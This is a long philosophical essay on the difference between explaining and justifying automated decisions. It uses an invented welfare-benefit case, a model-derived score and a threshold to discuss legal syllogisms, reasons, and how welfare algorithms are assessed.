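# Explaining a verdict and justifying it: what reasons people and AI systems should give

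## The question and a case to test it on

A verdict is a decision that settles a question about a particular person or case, such as whether a defendant is guilty, a claimant is entitled to a benefit, or an applicant gets a loan. Courts, public agencies and companies give verdicts every day, and many now use software that has learned from past cases. The person a verdict concerns, the decision subject, will often want to know why it went the way it did. Two kinds of reply are easy to confuse. An explanation is an account of how the verdict came about, while a justification gives the considerations that make it right, or at least acceptable by some stated standard.

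An invented case shows how explaining a verdict differs from justifying it. Ms A receives a monthly benefit at the single rate. Under the paying agency's rule, claimants who live with a partner are not entitled to that rate. The agency also uses a model, which is software trained on the files of claimants the agency investigated in earlier years. From Ms A's records, the model computes a probability of 0.87 that she lives with a partner. The agency acts on any probability above 0.80, so it cuts her payment and sends her a letter. Nobody has visited her flat or spoken to her. The agency does not know whether she lives with a partner, and the case leaves that open.

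Real systems come close to this. GIJN (the Global Investigative Journalism Network) reports that several Danish pension and childcare schemes pay single people a supplement, and that the authorities use an algorithm called Really Single to predict a person's family or relationship status. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes the wider system at Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that paid benefits to about 2.4 million people in 2021. The authority's fraud models use household size, household composition and evidence of cohabitation to find people whose circumstances differ from the norm. The Danish authorities dispute specific findings of the report, and Udbetaling Danmark says its controls are proportionate and lawful.

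One large difference is that the Danish models pick out people for investigation but do not themselves cut anyone's payment. Ms A's agency skips the investigation and bases its verdict entirely on the model's number. That is harsher than the Danish practice, but not far-fetched. In earlier research on Dutch childcare benefits, Amnesty International found that people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, which made both an investigation and a suspension of their benefits more likely.

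### What Ms A might be asking

Suppose Ms A phones the agency and asks why it cut her payment. The official could explain that the system read her records, the model computed 0.87, and the payment software made the cut because that was above 0.80. This explanation may be accurate in every detail, but Ms A could still reply that she was asking what gives the agency the right to take the money, not how its computers work.

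*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap with a bank loan. The bank tells an applicant that his income is below the threshold for covering the instalments. If it stops there, he can fairly ask why the bank chose that threshold. If it also tells him that the threshold is meant to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot repay, and how it arrived at the figure, he has reasons he might accept even if he dislikes the result.

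So the official could instead answer that the single rate is for people who do not live with a partner, and that you live with one. This justification mentions neither the model nor the score, and it would be just as good if a letter from a neighbour had started the case.

"But I don't live with a partner," says Ms A. She is now asking what evidence the agency has for believing that she does. The only candid answer is the 0.87 and the records from which the model computed it. The number is therefore both a step in how the agency reached the verdict and its reason for believing a fact on which the verdict depends. This double role is probably a good part of why people confuse explanation with justification when a model is involved.

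She may also want to know who answers for the cut. Accountability means that a decision-maker must answer to someone who can judge the answer and impose consequences. Tajouri and colleagues take a similar definition from earlier work, in which accountability is a duty to give justifications, with possible sanctions if they are inadequate. An official who recites the rule perfectly but has no power to restore the payment, and no superior who will look at the file, has not given Ms A accountability. According to Amnesty International, Danish administrative law does not require an authority to tell people that the case against them began with an algorithm, and people who never learn this cannot effectively challenge it.

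### Reasons for a verdict and reasons behind it

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a verdict, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the decision-maker did act, good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, and also her motivating reason if she acts on it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing child obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

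Something similar could happen at the benefits agency. Perhaps the manager who approved the cuts cared only about a savings target. If Ms A does live with a partner, there is a normative reason for the cut all the same. (There may be others against it, for instance that she will lose her flat. Normative reasons can outweigh one another.)

Suppose that the manager is conscientious and Ms A lives alone. The manager acts on the supposed fact that she has a partner, but under the rule there is no reason for the cut. Othello similarly kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place. Because of cases like his, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a further kind of reason, the explanatory reason. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello, but the fact that he believed in it explains the killing. For Ms A, the corresponding fact is that the model gave 0.87, which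 helps to explain the cut whether or not she lives with a partner.

### Deduction, induction and statistical inference

The official's short justification has a familiar logical shape:

> No claimant who lives with a partner is entitled to the single rate.
> Ms A lives with a partner.
> Therefore, Ms A is not entitled to the single rate.

This is a deduction, an argument whose premises are meant to guarantee its conclusion. The textbook example is that Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. A deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of an argument that is valid but not sound: every toaster is made of gold, anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can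 travel through time.

The argument about Ms A is also valid, and would be even if she had lived alone for twenty years. Its soundness is in doubt only because its second premise is. Showing that the premise is false would not prove that she is entitled to the money, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. She might be ineligible because her income is over the limit, for example, but the agency would need a different argument to show that.

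Lawyers know this pattern. In an example from Ellsworth's *Legal Reasoning* (2005), a shop sells beer to a 16-year-old, the law prohibits selling alcohol to anyone under 21, and so the shop is guilty. Lawyers call such cases easy. Cases are harder when the two sides give different accounts of the facts or when a word in the rule is vague. "Lives with a partner" would soon cause difficulty, because it may or may not cover a boyfriend who keeps his own flat and stays four nights a week.

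Induction draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. If investigators found a partner in every past file where the claimant shared a bank account with another adult, they may conclude that the next such file will probably show one too. The conclusion of an inductive argument can be false even when all its premises are true. According to Oklahoma State University's *Inductive Reasoning and Arguments*, the right test is whether the premises make the conclusion probable, which is a matter of degree.

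Statistical inference here means drawing a conclusion about one case from frequencies in a group of similar cases. Statisticians use the term more widely, chiefly for estimating facts about a population from a sample. For example, most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates probably eats olives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* uses this argument as its example of induction in the broad sense. The narrower terms are useful here because the agency's model learns a pattern from old files by induction, and the agency then applies that pattern to Ms A by statistical inference.

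The same article argues that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to sort arguments into deductive and inductive ones. It gives this example: it has rained every day this month; if it has rained every day this month, it will probably rain today; so it will probably rain today. The word "probably" makes the argument look inductive, but the conclusion follows with certainty from the premises. An agency can construct a valid argument in the same way: whoever scores above 0.80 loses the single rate; Ms A scored 0.87; therefore Ms A loses the single rate. If the agency does work that way, the premises are also true. But the first premise describes the agency's own practice, while the rule it is supposed to follow concerns who lives with whom and contains nothing about scores.

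### A score is not yet a verdict

A learned model is built from past cases whose outcomes are known. A learning procedure searches for a formula that estimates the outcome well from a person's records, such as registered address and household composition. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares the ideal result to a statistical lookup table that gives, for every combination of records, the frequency of the outcome among people with that combination. A threshold then turns the formula's score into a verdict, which is a cut for everyone above the threshold and no cut for everyone else.

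No agency could fill in such a table, because twenty yes-or-no entries already allow more than a million combinations, most of which will never appear in the files. The model has to estimate the rates for those combinations from cases that look similar. Still, the 0.87 is an estimate of how often people with records like Ms A's turn out to live with a partner.

The verdict differs from the score because it changes what Ms A gets paid. Tajouri and colleagues argue that most automated systems produce a recommendation, which someone can follow or ignore, while a decision alters the state of affairs. Ms A's agency tied the decision to the recommendation in advance. The human choice that matters most for her may well have happened months earlier, when somebody set the threshold at 0.80. If it had been 0.90, she would have kept her money on the same records and the same score.

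*Classification* sets out the standard answer, which is that the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful cut and a wrongful payment are equally bad, the agency should cut whenever the probability is above one half, because that produces the fewest errors. If wrongful cuts are worse, the threshold should be higher. For a claimant who scores exactly 0.80, a cut has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and leaving the payment alone has an 80 per cent chance. The expected harms balance only if a wrongful cut is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, since 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1. By setting the threshold at 0.80, the agency has in effect adopted that ratio, whether or not anyone there thought of it that way. Data from old files cannot show that four is the right figure, so it needs a separate justification.

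### Two disputes

One dispute is whether a verdict needs a deductive justification. Demanding one has clear advantages. Ms A can see what she has to attack, either the rule or the statement about her household, and another claimant with the same facts should get the same result. But the rule can't establish that Ms A lives with a partner. That premise has to come from records, witnesses or a score, any of which can mislead. If an agency may rely on a premise that is merely probable, much of the justification lies outside the deduction, which doesn't settle how probable the premise must be or whether evidence about other people is the right kind to support it.

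The other dispute is whether an account of how a verdict arose can stand in for a justification. If the agency gave Ms A everything it has: the code, the old files and a complete record of the computation, she would know how the cut came about but might still have no reason to think that 0.80 is a fair threshold. The account could still help her by revealing an error that invalidates the verdict, for example if the model wrongly classified her brother, who is registered at the same address, as her partner. An agency could also argue that a procedure with a good enough track record is itself a reason to accept its results, much as patients accept a blood test without understanding the chemistry.

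The practice of human decision-makers does not settle the matter. Ellsworth points out that jurors give no reasons for their verdicts. Judges often do, but the American judge Benjamin Cardozo observed in 1921 that judges find it surprisingly hard to describe how they decide. Such a judge can offer a justification without much of an explanation. Ms A's agency is in nearly the opposite position. It has a full record of what its software did but can tell her very little about why the result is right.

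## Explaining a verdict and justifying it

An explanation of the cut in Ms A's payment is true or false depending on what happened, and an auditor could check it against the computer logs. A justification depends on facts the auditor couldn't settle from the logs: what the rule is, whether she lives with a partner, and whether anything else counts against the cut.

A justification gives the normative reasons for a verdict and has to show that they outweigh whatever counts against it. An explanation of a person's decision usually gives her motivating reasons, but it may also include influences she never considered, such as tiredness or a prejudice she would deny. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe a man, John, who donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the donation service will test for it. He could ask his doctor for a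 test but can't be bothered. His reason fully explains why he donates, and it counts slightly in favour of donating, since he will find out whether he has the disease. But it does not justify donating, because he could learn the same thing from his doctor's test without putting other patients at risk.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how a scientist comes to think of a theory, from the context of justification, how she defends it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the experimental evidence, and would do so however he had got the idea.

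Wasserstrom (1961), in *The Judicial Decision*, applied the distinction to judges. At the time, legal formalists held that judges derive their decisions from rules, while the American realists thought that judges often decide on a hunch and look for the rules afterwards. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, recounts Wasserstrom's answer that the formalists were studying how judges justify decisions and the realists how judges reach them, so both could be right about the same judge. Babic and colleagues give the example of an American judge who must decide whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act includes wetlands. Her wish to protect wetlands may explain her reading of the statute, but whether that reading is justified depends on factors such as what the drafters intended and whether wetlands connect to rivers.

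Wasserstrom thought legal theory should concentrate on justification and leave discovery aside. Some later writers doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly. Silveira discusses Bruce Anderson, who considered using "discovery" for the stage at which a judge gets an idea and "justification" for the stage at which she tests it. He rejected this because testing an idea also takes fresh insight. A judge might start drafting an opinion in favour of a tenant, find no sound argument for it, and decide for the landlord instead, in which case her search for a justification was part of how she reached the verdict.

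This is a good objection to treating discovery and justification as successive stages. It is weaker against distinguishing the two questions, because one can still ask how the judge came to favour the landlord and, separately, whether the law supports that verdict. Silveira proposes distinguishing reasons, acts and processes in both discovery and justification. For example, reaching a decision and writing it up are different acts, even if the same reasons appear in both.

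### Four letters to Ms A

The agency can answer both questions, either one, or neither, because they are separate. Suppose that Ms A does live with a partner. His name is on the lease, and they have both told the housing office that they are a couple. The agency could write to her that the software cut her payment because the model scored her at 0.87. It could add that the single rate is only for people who do not live with a partner, and that the lease and her own statement show that she lives with one. That letter would both explain the decision and justify it. If the agency left out the model and the score, the letter would only justify the decision, and she would probably assume that an official had read her lease.

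Now suppose she lives alone, and the agency sends her a complete and accurate account of the records, the score and the threshold. She has an explanation but no justification, because the rule provides no reason for the cut.

An agency that writes only that "following a review, your entitlement has changed" gives her neither an explanation nor a justification. Nor does an agency that falsely tells her an inspector visited her flat and met her partner there, although that letter would look as complete as any of the other letters to someone who did not know the facts.

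Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, would question whether the fact that Ms A lives alone is enough to make the cut unjustified. They argue that if a model pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and the institution applies it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. Their examples include refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it and denying parole to a prisoner who would not have reoffended. The idea comes from John Rawls, who held that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions.

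In those examples nobody could have known the outcome in advance, but whether Ms A lives alone is a present fact that a visit might settle. Loi and colleagues also allow for information that exists but is too costly or intrusive to collect, so perhaps the agency could use that to defend its policy of acting on scores. But a reasonable policy would not make Ms A ineligible, and the verdict about her could still be wrong. Once she shows that she lives alone, the agency has no reason under its own rule to keep the money.

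### The basis of a verdict

From the letter that left out the model, Ms A learned why the cut was right but drew a false conclusion about how it came about. She was wrong about the basis of the verdict, meaning the considerations or processes that actually produced it. An explanation describes the basis and can be mistaken about it, while a justification might not mention the basis at all.

The theory of knowledge has a closely related distinction between propositional justification, which means having good grounds available for a belief, and doxastic justification, which means basing the belief on those grounds. Suppose a detective believes the butler is guilty because he dislikes butlers, and his unopened file contains the butler's fingerprints from the murder weapon. He has propositional justification for his belief but not doxastic justification. The difference matters because he is right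 only by luck, since he would have arrested the butler even if the fingerprints had been the gardener's.

The agency is in the same position if it has Ms A's lease on file but its software never used the lease. There were good grounds for the cut, but the agency made it on other grounds. If she had been living alone and the model had used the same records, she would still have lost her money.

People disagree about whether a justification is good enough if it omits the true basis for the verdict. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Silveira also discusses, distinguished conforming to a reason from complying with it. A person conforms by doing what the reason requires, even by chance, and complies only if the reason guides her. Raz held that conformity is what matters. This is fairly plausible for a single verdict, since a claimant who isn't entitled to the money hasn't lost anything she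 was owed. It is less reassuring when an agency decides thousands of cases the same way, because the agency can't expect to be lucky in all of them.

Requiring certain steps doesn't solve the problem because, as Silveira notes, a decision-maker can complete a step without its content influencing the result. If the law required a home visit, an inspector could report one toothbrush and one chair in Ms A's home, and the agency could file the report without reading it.

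The basis can also go back a long way. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects, and separates five things she might be asking when she asks why:

- which of her recorded features caused the rejection;
- which features merely correlated with it;
- what statistical assumptions the algorithm used in training and what it optimised;
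- what part the particular training data played;
- which facts about her the company turned into quantities in the first place.

Most research on explaining such algorithms has dealt with the features. But suppose the company defines a good employee as one who is likely to stay for a long time, because it finds staff turnover expensive. Nora could learn exactly which features counted against her without learning about this definition. The definition is a choice that people made, so once she knows about it, she can ask them to defend it. All five answers are explanations, but some bring her much closer to what needs justifying.

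### Red sports cars and medical bills

Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, completely transparent algorithm for managing the queue for donated organs. It relies on legitimate factors and weighs them appropriately, except that it reduces a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this algorithm, and understanding it will make them trust it less. A patient who asks why he is so far down the queue can get a true and complete explanation and still be right to complain.

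Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding a system is neither sufficient nor necessary for trusting it, since people reasonably rely on paracetamol although researchers still do not fully know how it works. The sports-car example shows that a perfect explanation can fail to justify anything, but it also shows a use for explanations that the paper makes little of. The patients know about the penalty only because the algorithm is transparent. If the hospital had kept the rule secret and given each driver a respectable medical reason against him, every one of those reasons might have been true, and the penalty could have gone unnoticed for years. Babic and colleagues accept, in a footnote, that people can lose trust in an algorithm by learning how it works. So an explanation may be useful for undermining a justification even when it can't provide one.

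Real faults are usually hard to see. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that a healthcare system used to allocate resources to patients. The algorithm used expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Among patients with the same expected spending, Black patients were much sicker than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

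A patient who missed out could have received a flawless explanation, listing their records, their expected spending and the cut-off, and seen nothing odd in it. Finding the fault required comparing expected spending with how ill the patients were, which is not part of the calculation. Calling the result wrong also requires a view about who should get the help. If it should go to the sickest, the algorithm was treating Black patients wrongly. Spending might be a defensible proxy if help should go to whoever would benefit most, but only if people who use less care also gain less from extra help, which seems doubtful if they use less because they have trouble getting it. On either view, describing the calculation doesn't justify the result, because a justification has to state the criterion and show that the proxy tracks it.

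Ms A's score has a similar weakness. The model learned from what investigators had recorded in old files, which may not match who was living with whom.

### Acceptance or correctness

So far, "justification" has meant an account of what makes a verdict right, or at least acceptable by a stated standard. People disagree about whether being right or meeting a stated standard matters more.

Tajouri and colleagues define a justification by its aim of getting its recipient to accept the decision as legitimate. They draw on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning its audience's agreement, and on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who modeled rational communication as an impartial discussion in search of the best argument. A justification can appeal to technical standards, legal or moral norms, or values the recipient shares. It can also develop through an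 exchange of arguments, which the researchers think works best when the two sides' interests diverge.

The rival account holds that a justification gives the considerations that make the verdict correct by the standard that applies to it. In medicine, these might be facts about what a treatment would do and what the patient cares about. Babic and colleagues lean toward this account when they reject counting opinions as a way to find out what is right. They point out that slavery in America was wrong, however many people supported it.

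To see where the accounts differ, suppose the agency tells Ms A that anyone who shares a bank account with another adult counts as living with a partner. There is no such law, and she shares the account with her elderly mother, but she believes the official and does not appeal. The agency has justified the cut if acceptance is all that matters, but not on the correctness account. Tajouri and colleagues recognise this danger in their example of a company that automatically rejects applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy, but its real motive may be to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. They regard its explanation as a socially acceptable story more than a sincere account of why the decision is legitimate. They also want the recipient's agreement to come from reasoned deliberation, and Ms A would withdraw hers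 as soon as she looked up the law. This requirement is sensible, but it makes her actual acceptance less important and brings their account much closer to the correctness account.

In the opposite case, the argument is sound but the recipient rejects it. Suppose Ms A does live with a partner, and the official explains the rule and the lease to her. She replies that the rule is absurd and hangs up. On the correctness account, the official gave her a justification and she refused it. On the acceptance account, the official failed to justify the verdict, at least to her, though Tajouri and colleagues could say that a reasonable person would have accepted the argument.

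Many people in their study of university admissions in France are in a similar position to hers. The designers of the national platform, Parcoursup, consider it fully legal, and rejected applicants with good grades mostly don't dispute that. These applicants believe that good students deserve places on the courses they choose, so showing that the platform is legal doesn't answer their complaint. The correctness account has its own difficulty here, because it requires a justification to track the right standard, and the two sides disagree about what would make an admission decision correct.

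Even a standard that everyone accepts at first may need to be reconsidered. Babic and colleagues give the example of a flu outbreak in which doctors have agreed to treat the sickest patients first, but Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The criterion may still be acceptable if the white patients really are sicker, but if the doctors are overlooking illness in Black patients, they aren't following it.

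The correctness account gives the better definition, because if acceptance were enough, a skilled liar could justify any verdict. Whether a person accepts an argument is still evidence of whether it is correct. Ms A knows more about her household than the agency does, so although she may reject its argument out of stubbornness, she may also know a fact it missed, such as that the person on the lease is her brother.

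### When one answer does both jobs

An official who has refused a claim might explain that she did so because the claimant's savings were over the limit. This tells the claimant both what moved her and what counts in favour of the refusal. Such answers are common in ordinary conversation, and they suggest that the distinction between explaining and justifying is artificial. Donald Davidson's influential 1963 account of action partly supports this objection. For Davidson, the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action and also shows what she saw in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes motivating reasons as ones that the agent takes to justify what she does. Explaining an action by the agent's reasons therefore always involves a justification of a sort, the one she believed she had.

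If the savings really were over the limit, and nothing outweighed that, the official's answer fully explains and justifies her decision. If she misread a bank statement, it only explains the decision. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who disqualifies an applicant called April because she is a Black woman. His reason fully explains the decision and also shows that it was wrong. An explanation of this kind reliably gives people something definite to assess. That is a large part of why Baum and colleagues want decision-support software to explain its advice in terms of reasons, so that the person who decides can properly bear responsibility.

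Babic and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of reason more sharply, but one of their examples is a problem for them. A child throws a rock at a window, and the parent asks for an explanation. The parent wants to hear why the child thought this was acceptable, not how the child bent down and moved an arm. Babic and colleagues take this to be a request for normative reasons. But what the child thought acceptable is a fact about the child's motivation, and the arm movements are not reasons of any kind. The parent seems to want an answer that both explains and justifies the throw, or at least tries to.

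A model can't give that sort of answer on its own account. Babic and colleagues observe that machines do not generally have readily discernible motivations. The software that cut Ms A's payment did not consider anything a reason to cut it. The nearest equivalent is the purpose for which people designed it. Loi and colleagues want institutions to publish that purpose, how the designers translated it into something measurable, how well the system performs, and proof that the institution applies it consistently. In their example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists, and the vendor discloses that the system treats letting in a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad. This disclosure helps explain whom the system stops. It also lets security experts dispute that weighting, since they may think that missing a terrorist is far worse.

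The agency could do the same for its threshold by telling Ms A that it chose 0.80 because it considers a wrongful cut four times as bad as a wrongful payment. She would then know why a score of 0.87 cost her the money, and she could reply that four times is much too low for someone who may lose her flat. But this works as an explanation only if somebody at the agency chose the threshold for that reason. If a contractor left it at the default setting, the argument about the two kinds of mistake may still be a good after-the-fact justification for 0.80, but it doesn't explain how the agency arrived at the number.

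## Deductive justification and how much of a verdict it can carry

However the agency came by its threshold, it can still fall back on the deduction from its rule about the single rate, which lawyers call a legal syllogism. With its lines numbered, it runs:

1. For every claimant: if the claimant lives with a partner, the claimant ought not to receive the single rate.
2. Ms A lives with a partner.
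3. Therefore, Ms A ought not to receive the single rate.

Lawyers call the statement of law in line 1 the major premise and the statement about one person in line 2 the minor premise. The conclusion is also a statement of law, but only about Ms A. It isn't a prediction of what she will be paid, since a disorganised agency might keep paying her the single rate for years.

In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria already wanted judges to construct a perfect syllogism in every criminal case, and warned that constructing even two would let in uncertainty. In *On the Legal Syllogism*, Duarte d'Almeida (2019) points out that nobody today claims that judging is merely mechanical deduction, and perhaps nobody ever did. He argues against a more modest view, held by many legal philosophers, that when a court properly justifies a decision by applying existing law, its argument can be rewritten as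 a legal syllogism.

### MacCormick's defence

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick gave one of the fullest defences of this view. He held that legal rules have the form "if certain facts obtain, a certain legal consequence ought to follow". Someone who accepts the rule and the facts about Ms A but insists that Ms A should get the single rate is contradicting herself. Defenders of the syllogism also appeal to the separation of powers. Legislatures make the rules and judges have a duty to apply them, so a judge who accepted the rule and the facts but withheld the consequence would be making her own law.

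MacCormick thought the argument in a good judicial opinion could be restated as a syllogism, however informally the judge put it. He did not think that judges reason in syllogisms or should write in them. He also thought deduction was only sometimes the whole argument. It can be in an easy case. If Ms A and her husband share a flat and a bed and have told the agency so, nobody needs to argue for line 2. In harder cases the judge must first defend her premises, and the deduction is only the last step.

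The Polish legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski called these two parts internal and external justification, and the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy made the distinction central to his theory of legal argument. Internal justification shows that the verdict follows from the premises, and external justification shows that the premises are true, or at least that there are good grounds for accepting them. An official who tells Ms A "you live with a partner, so you aren't entitled to the single rate" gives her an internal justification, with the rule left unstated, but no external justification.

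### What the deduction leaves open

Whether Ms A's boyfriend, who keeps his own flat, stays with her four nights a week is an ordinary question of fact. But whether that counts as living with a partner is what the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a hybrid question, one about whether what happened counts as, say, signing a document for the purpose of a particular rule. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) mentions an American appellate judge who asked an AI model for help with such a question. He had to consider whether putting in a sunken trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, which no amount of information about the trampoline would have settled.

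Alexy dealt with this by adding premises that connect the words of the rule to the facts. For Ms A the longer argument might be:

1. For every claimant: if the claimant lives with a partner, the claimant ought not to receive the single rate.
2. Anyone whose partner spends most nights at her home lives with a partner.
3. Anyone whose partner spends four nights a week at her home has a partner who spends most nights there.
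4. Ms A's partner spends four nights a week at her home.
5. Therefore, Ms A ought not to receive the single rate.

This argument is valid too, but line 2 is not in the agency's rule. Somebody made it up to close the gap, and somebody else could close it the other way by proposing that people live together only if neither has another home. The longer argument helps Ms A by making the choice visible, but it doesn't show that the agency chose correctly.

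Exceptions cause a different difficulty. If the regulations exempt claimants whose partner is in prison, line 1 is false. The agency has to add "and no exception applies" and then show that none does. It can check the written exceptions one by one, but a court might also refuse to apply the rule in a case its drafters never considered, such as that of a woman whose violent former partner has forced his way back into her flat. Adding a premise to a valid deduction never makes it invalid, but one new fact about Ms A can defeat a legal argument that looked complete. A defender of the syllogism can reply that line 1 was false all along. That reply is logically consistent, but it means that nobody can be quite certain of line 1 without having thought of every exception.

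Rules can also conflict. Suppose another rule entitles claimants to their current rate until the agency has given them a hearing. Ms A has had no hearing, so one valid argument concludes that she ought to get the single rate this month and another concludes that she ought not to. Logic shows that the agency can't accept all the premises, but it doesn't show which one to reject. Vincent Wellman, an American legal scholar, made this one of his main criticisms of the deductive account. Lawyers have principles for resolving such conflicts, for example that a later law overrides an earlier one, but those are further premises that someone may need to defend.

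And the deduction takes the facts as given, including the fact that there is a partner at all.

### The single woman who was married

Duarte d'Almeida has two objections to the syllogism. The first concerns its conclusion, and he illustrates it with an example from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Under an imaginary rule, anyone who calls another person a liar has a duty to pay that person $50. Barnewall called Adolphus a liar, so Barnewall has a duty to pay Adolphus $50. Gardner describes this conclusion as a ruling. Duarte d'Almeida objects that a ruling is something a judge does, and the premises contain nothing about what the judge ought to do.

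Ms A's case has the same gap. The argument shows at most that she ought not to receive the single rate. It doesn't follow that this official ought to stop the payment today, since he may lack the authority, or the law may require a month's notice. The obvious fix is to add a premise about what officials ought to do when claimants aren't entitled. Duarte d'Almeida accepts that this would make the argument valid, but he thinks it is useless if the original syllogism misrepresents how courts justify their claims about the law. This is his second objection, which he bases on a case from 1807.

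In *R v Luffe*, two justices of the peace had declared Luffe the father of Mary Taylor's child. A statute gave justices this power when a "single woman" had an illegitimate child whom the parish might have to support. Mary Taylor was married to someone else, so Luffe argued that the statute didn't cover her. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, disagreed. The Act existed to protect parishes from the cost of children born outside lawful matrimony, and he thought it covered a child of adultery just as much as a single woman's child. The court took itself to be applying the statute, but if the major premise is about single women, the minor premise has to be that Mary Taylor was single, which everyone in court knew was false.

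Duarte d'Almeida cites *Smith v Hughes*, a 1960 case in which the court convicted a prostitute of soliciting "in a street" although she had been on a balcony above it. Law textbooks use the case as a standard example of reading a statute by its purpose, which makes it harder for defenders of the syllogism to dismiss such cases as rare exceptions.

They could also say that the court took the real rule to be about women in general, single or married. Duarte d'Almeida replies that Lord Ellenborough asked only whether the statute applied to the case in front of him. He did not need to work out a condition covering every other case, and may not have been able to. Or they could use Alexy's method of connecting premises and say that Mary Taylor counted as single for the purpose of the Act. Duarte d'Almeida answers that this begs the question, because the court did not try to bring her under the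 word "single".

This last answer is slightly too hasty, because MacCormick claimed only that the argument *could* be restated as a syllogism, and judges often leave out premises. But if we can find a suitable premise whatever the court says, we learn very little about how it justified its decision by restating its argument this way.

Duarte d'Almeida's own proposal is also deductive. A judge who has to decide a case ought to do whatever counts as applying the provisions that apply to it; this provision applies to this case; convicting the defendant is what counts as applying it; so the judge ought to convict. The premises include the claim that the provision applies, but not the content of the rule. Nearly all the difficulty is now in that claim, and he acknowledges that how courts justify it needs more work.

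Duarte d'Almeida's account fits Lord Ellenborough better than it fits Ms A's agency. A court can decide that a provision applies to one case without saying exactly which other cases it covers. He accepts that the court must treat relevantly similar cases alike, but denies that it must say which similarities are relevant. By contrast, a fixed formula and threshold in software determine the answer for every possible combination of records before anyone applies. The agency has therefore adopted a general condition, whether or not anyone there can put it into words, and Ms A can reasonably ask it to defend that condition.

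### The realists

Wasserstrom's distinction between discovery and justification answers the realists' claim that judges decide on a hunch, and Hart gave much the same answer. But this answer doesn't address a further complaint that some realists made. Jerome Frank, the most forceful of them, nearly despaired of any standards for telling good judicial arguments from bad ones. Lawyers can all point to cases that courts decided in opposite ways on seemingly identical facts. If the law contains enough rules, exceptions and precedents, a competent judge can write a respectable argument for either side, and checking whether the argument is valid won't show which side should have won.

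Wellman (1985), in *Practical Reasoning and Judicial Justification*, replies that lawyers argue about whether a decision is well reasoned, which would be pointless unless they shared some standards. This shows only that lawyers assume such standards exist. Still, the reply is a fair objection to anyone who calls a particular opinion badly argued and also says that no legal argument is better than another.

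Wellman himself thinks judges justify decisions by reasoning from ends to means. That describes *Luffe* rather well and could also help Ms A. Suppose the single rate exists because it costs more to live alone. A boyfriend who stays four nights a week but pays none of her rent doesn't reduce her costs much, so paying her the single rate serves the rule's purpose. Such an argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion, because the agency may have other purposes, such as having a test that officials can easily check.

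Any legal system still needs at least some deductive reasoning from legal concepts, as Pildes observes in *Forms of Formalism*. The classical formalists went further and claimed that the law was a complete system from which one could derive the right answer to every case. One can give up that claim and still expect an official to notice when her conclusion doesn't follow from her premises.

### Validity is cheap

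One can easily construct a valid argument for any verdict. If the agency wanted to cut Ms A's payment because her name begins with A, it would need only the premise that anyone with such a name loses the single rate. The opposite premise, that anyone with such a name keeps the single rate, would give an equally valid argument for protecting her payment. In general, an agency can validly derive any refusal from any list of a person's features by adding the premise "whoever has these features is refused".

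The same goes for the output of a model. Suppose the agency's model is much simpler than any real one, with only two entries. It starts at −0.8, adds 1.5 if the claimant shares a bank account with another adult, and adds 1.2 if another adult is registered at her address. It converts the total, t, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). Both entries are true of Ms A, so t is 1.9 and the probability is 0.87. Anyone who accepts the weights, the entries and the formula has to accept that number, because it follows from them by arithmetic.

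But if the weight for the second registered adult had been 0.6, the total would have been 1.3 and the probability 0.79. Ms A would have kept her money, and that calculation would have been equally valid. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights and usually pick each word partly at random, but their output also follows from the premises once these include the random picks.

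So we can't defend a result by showing that it follows from the system, since the results of a badly designed system also follow from that system. Ms A's complaint would be about the premises, for instance why a second adult at her address is worth 1.2.

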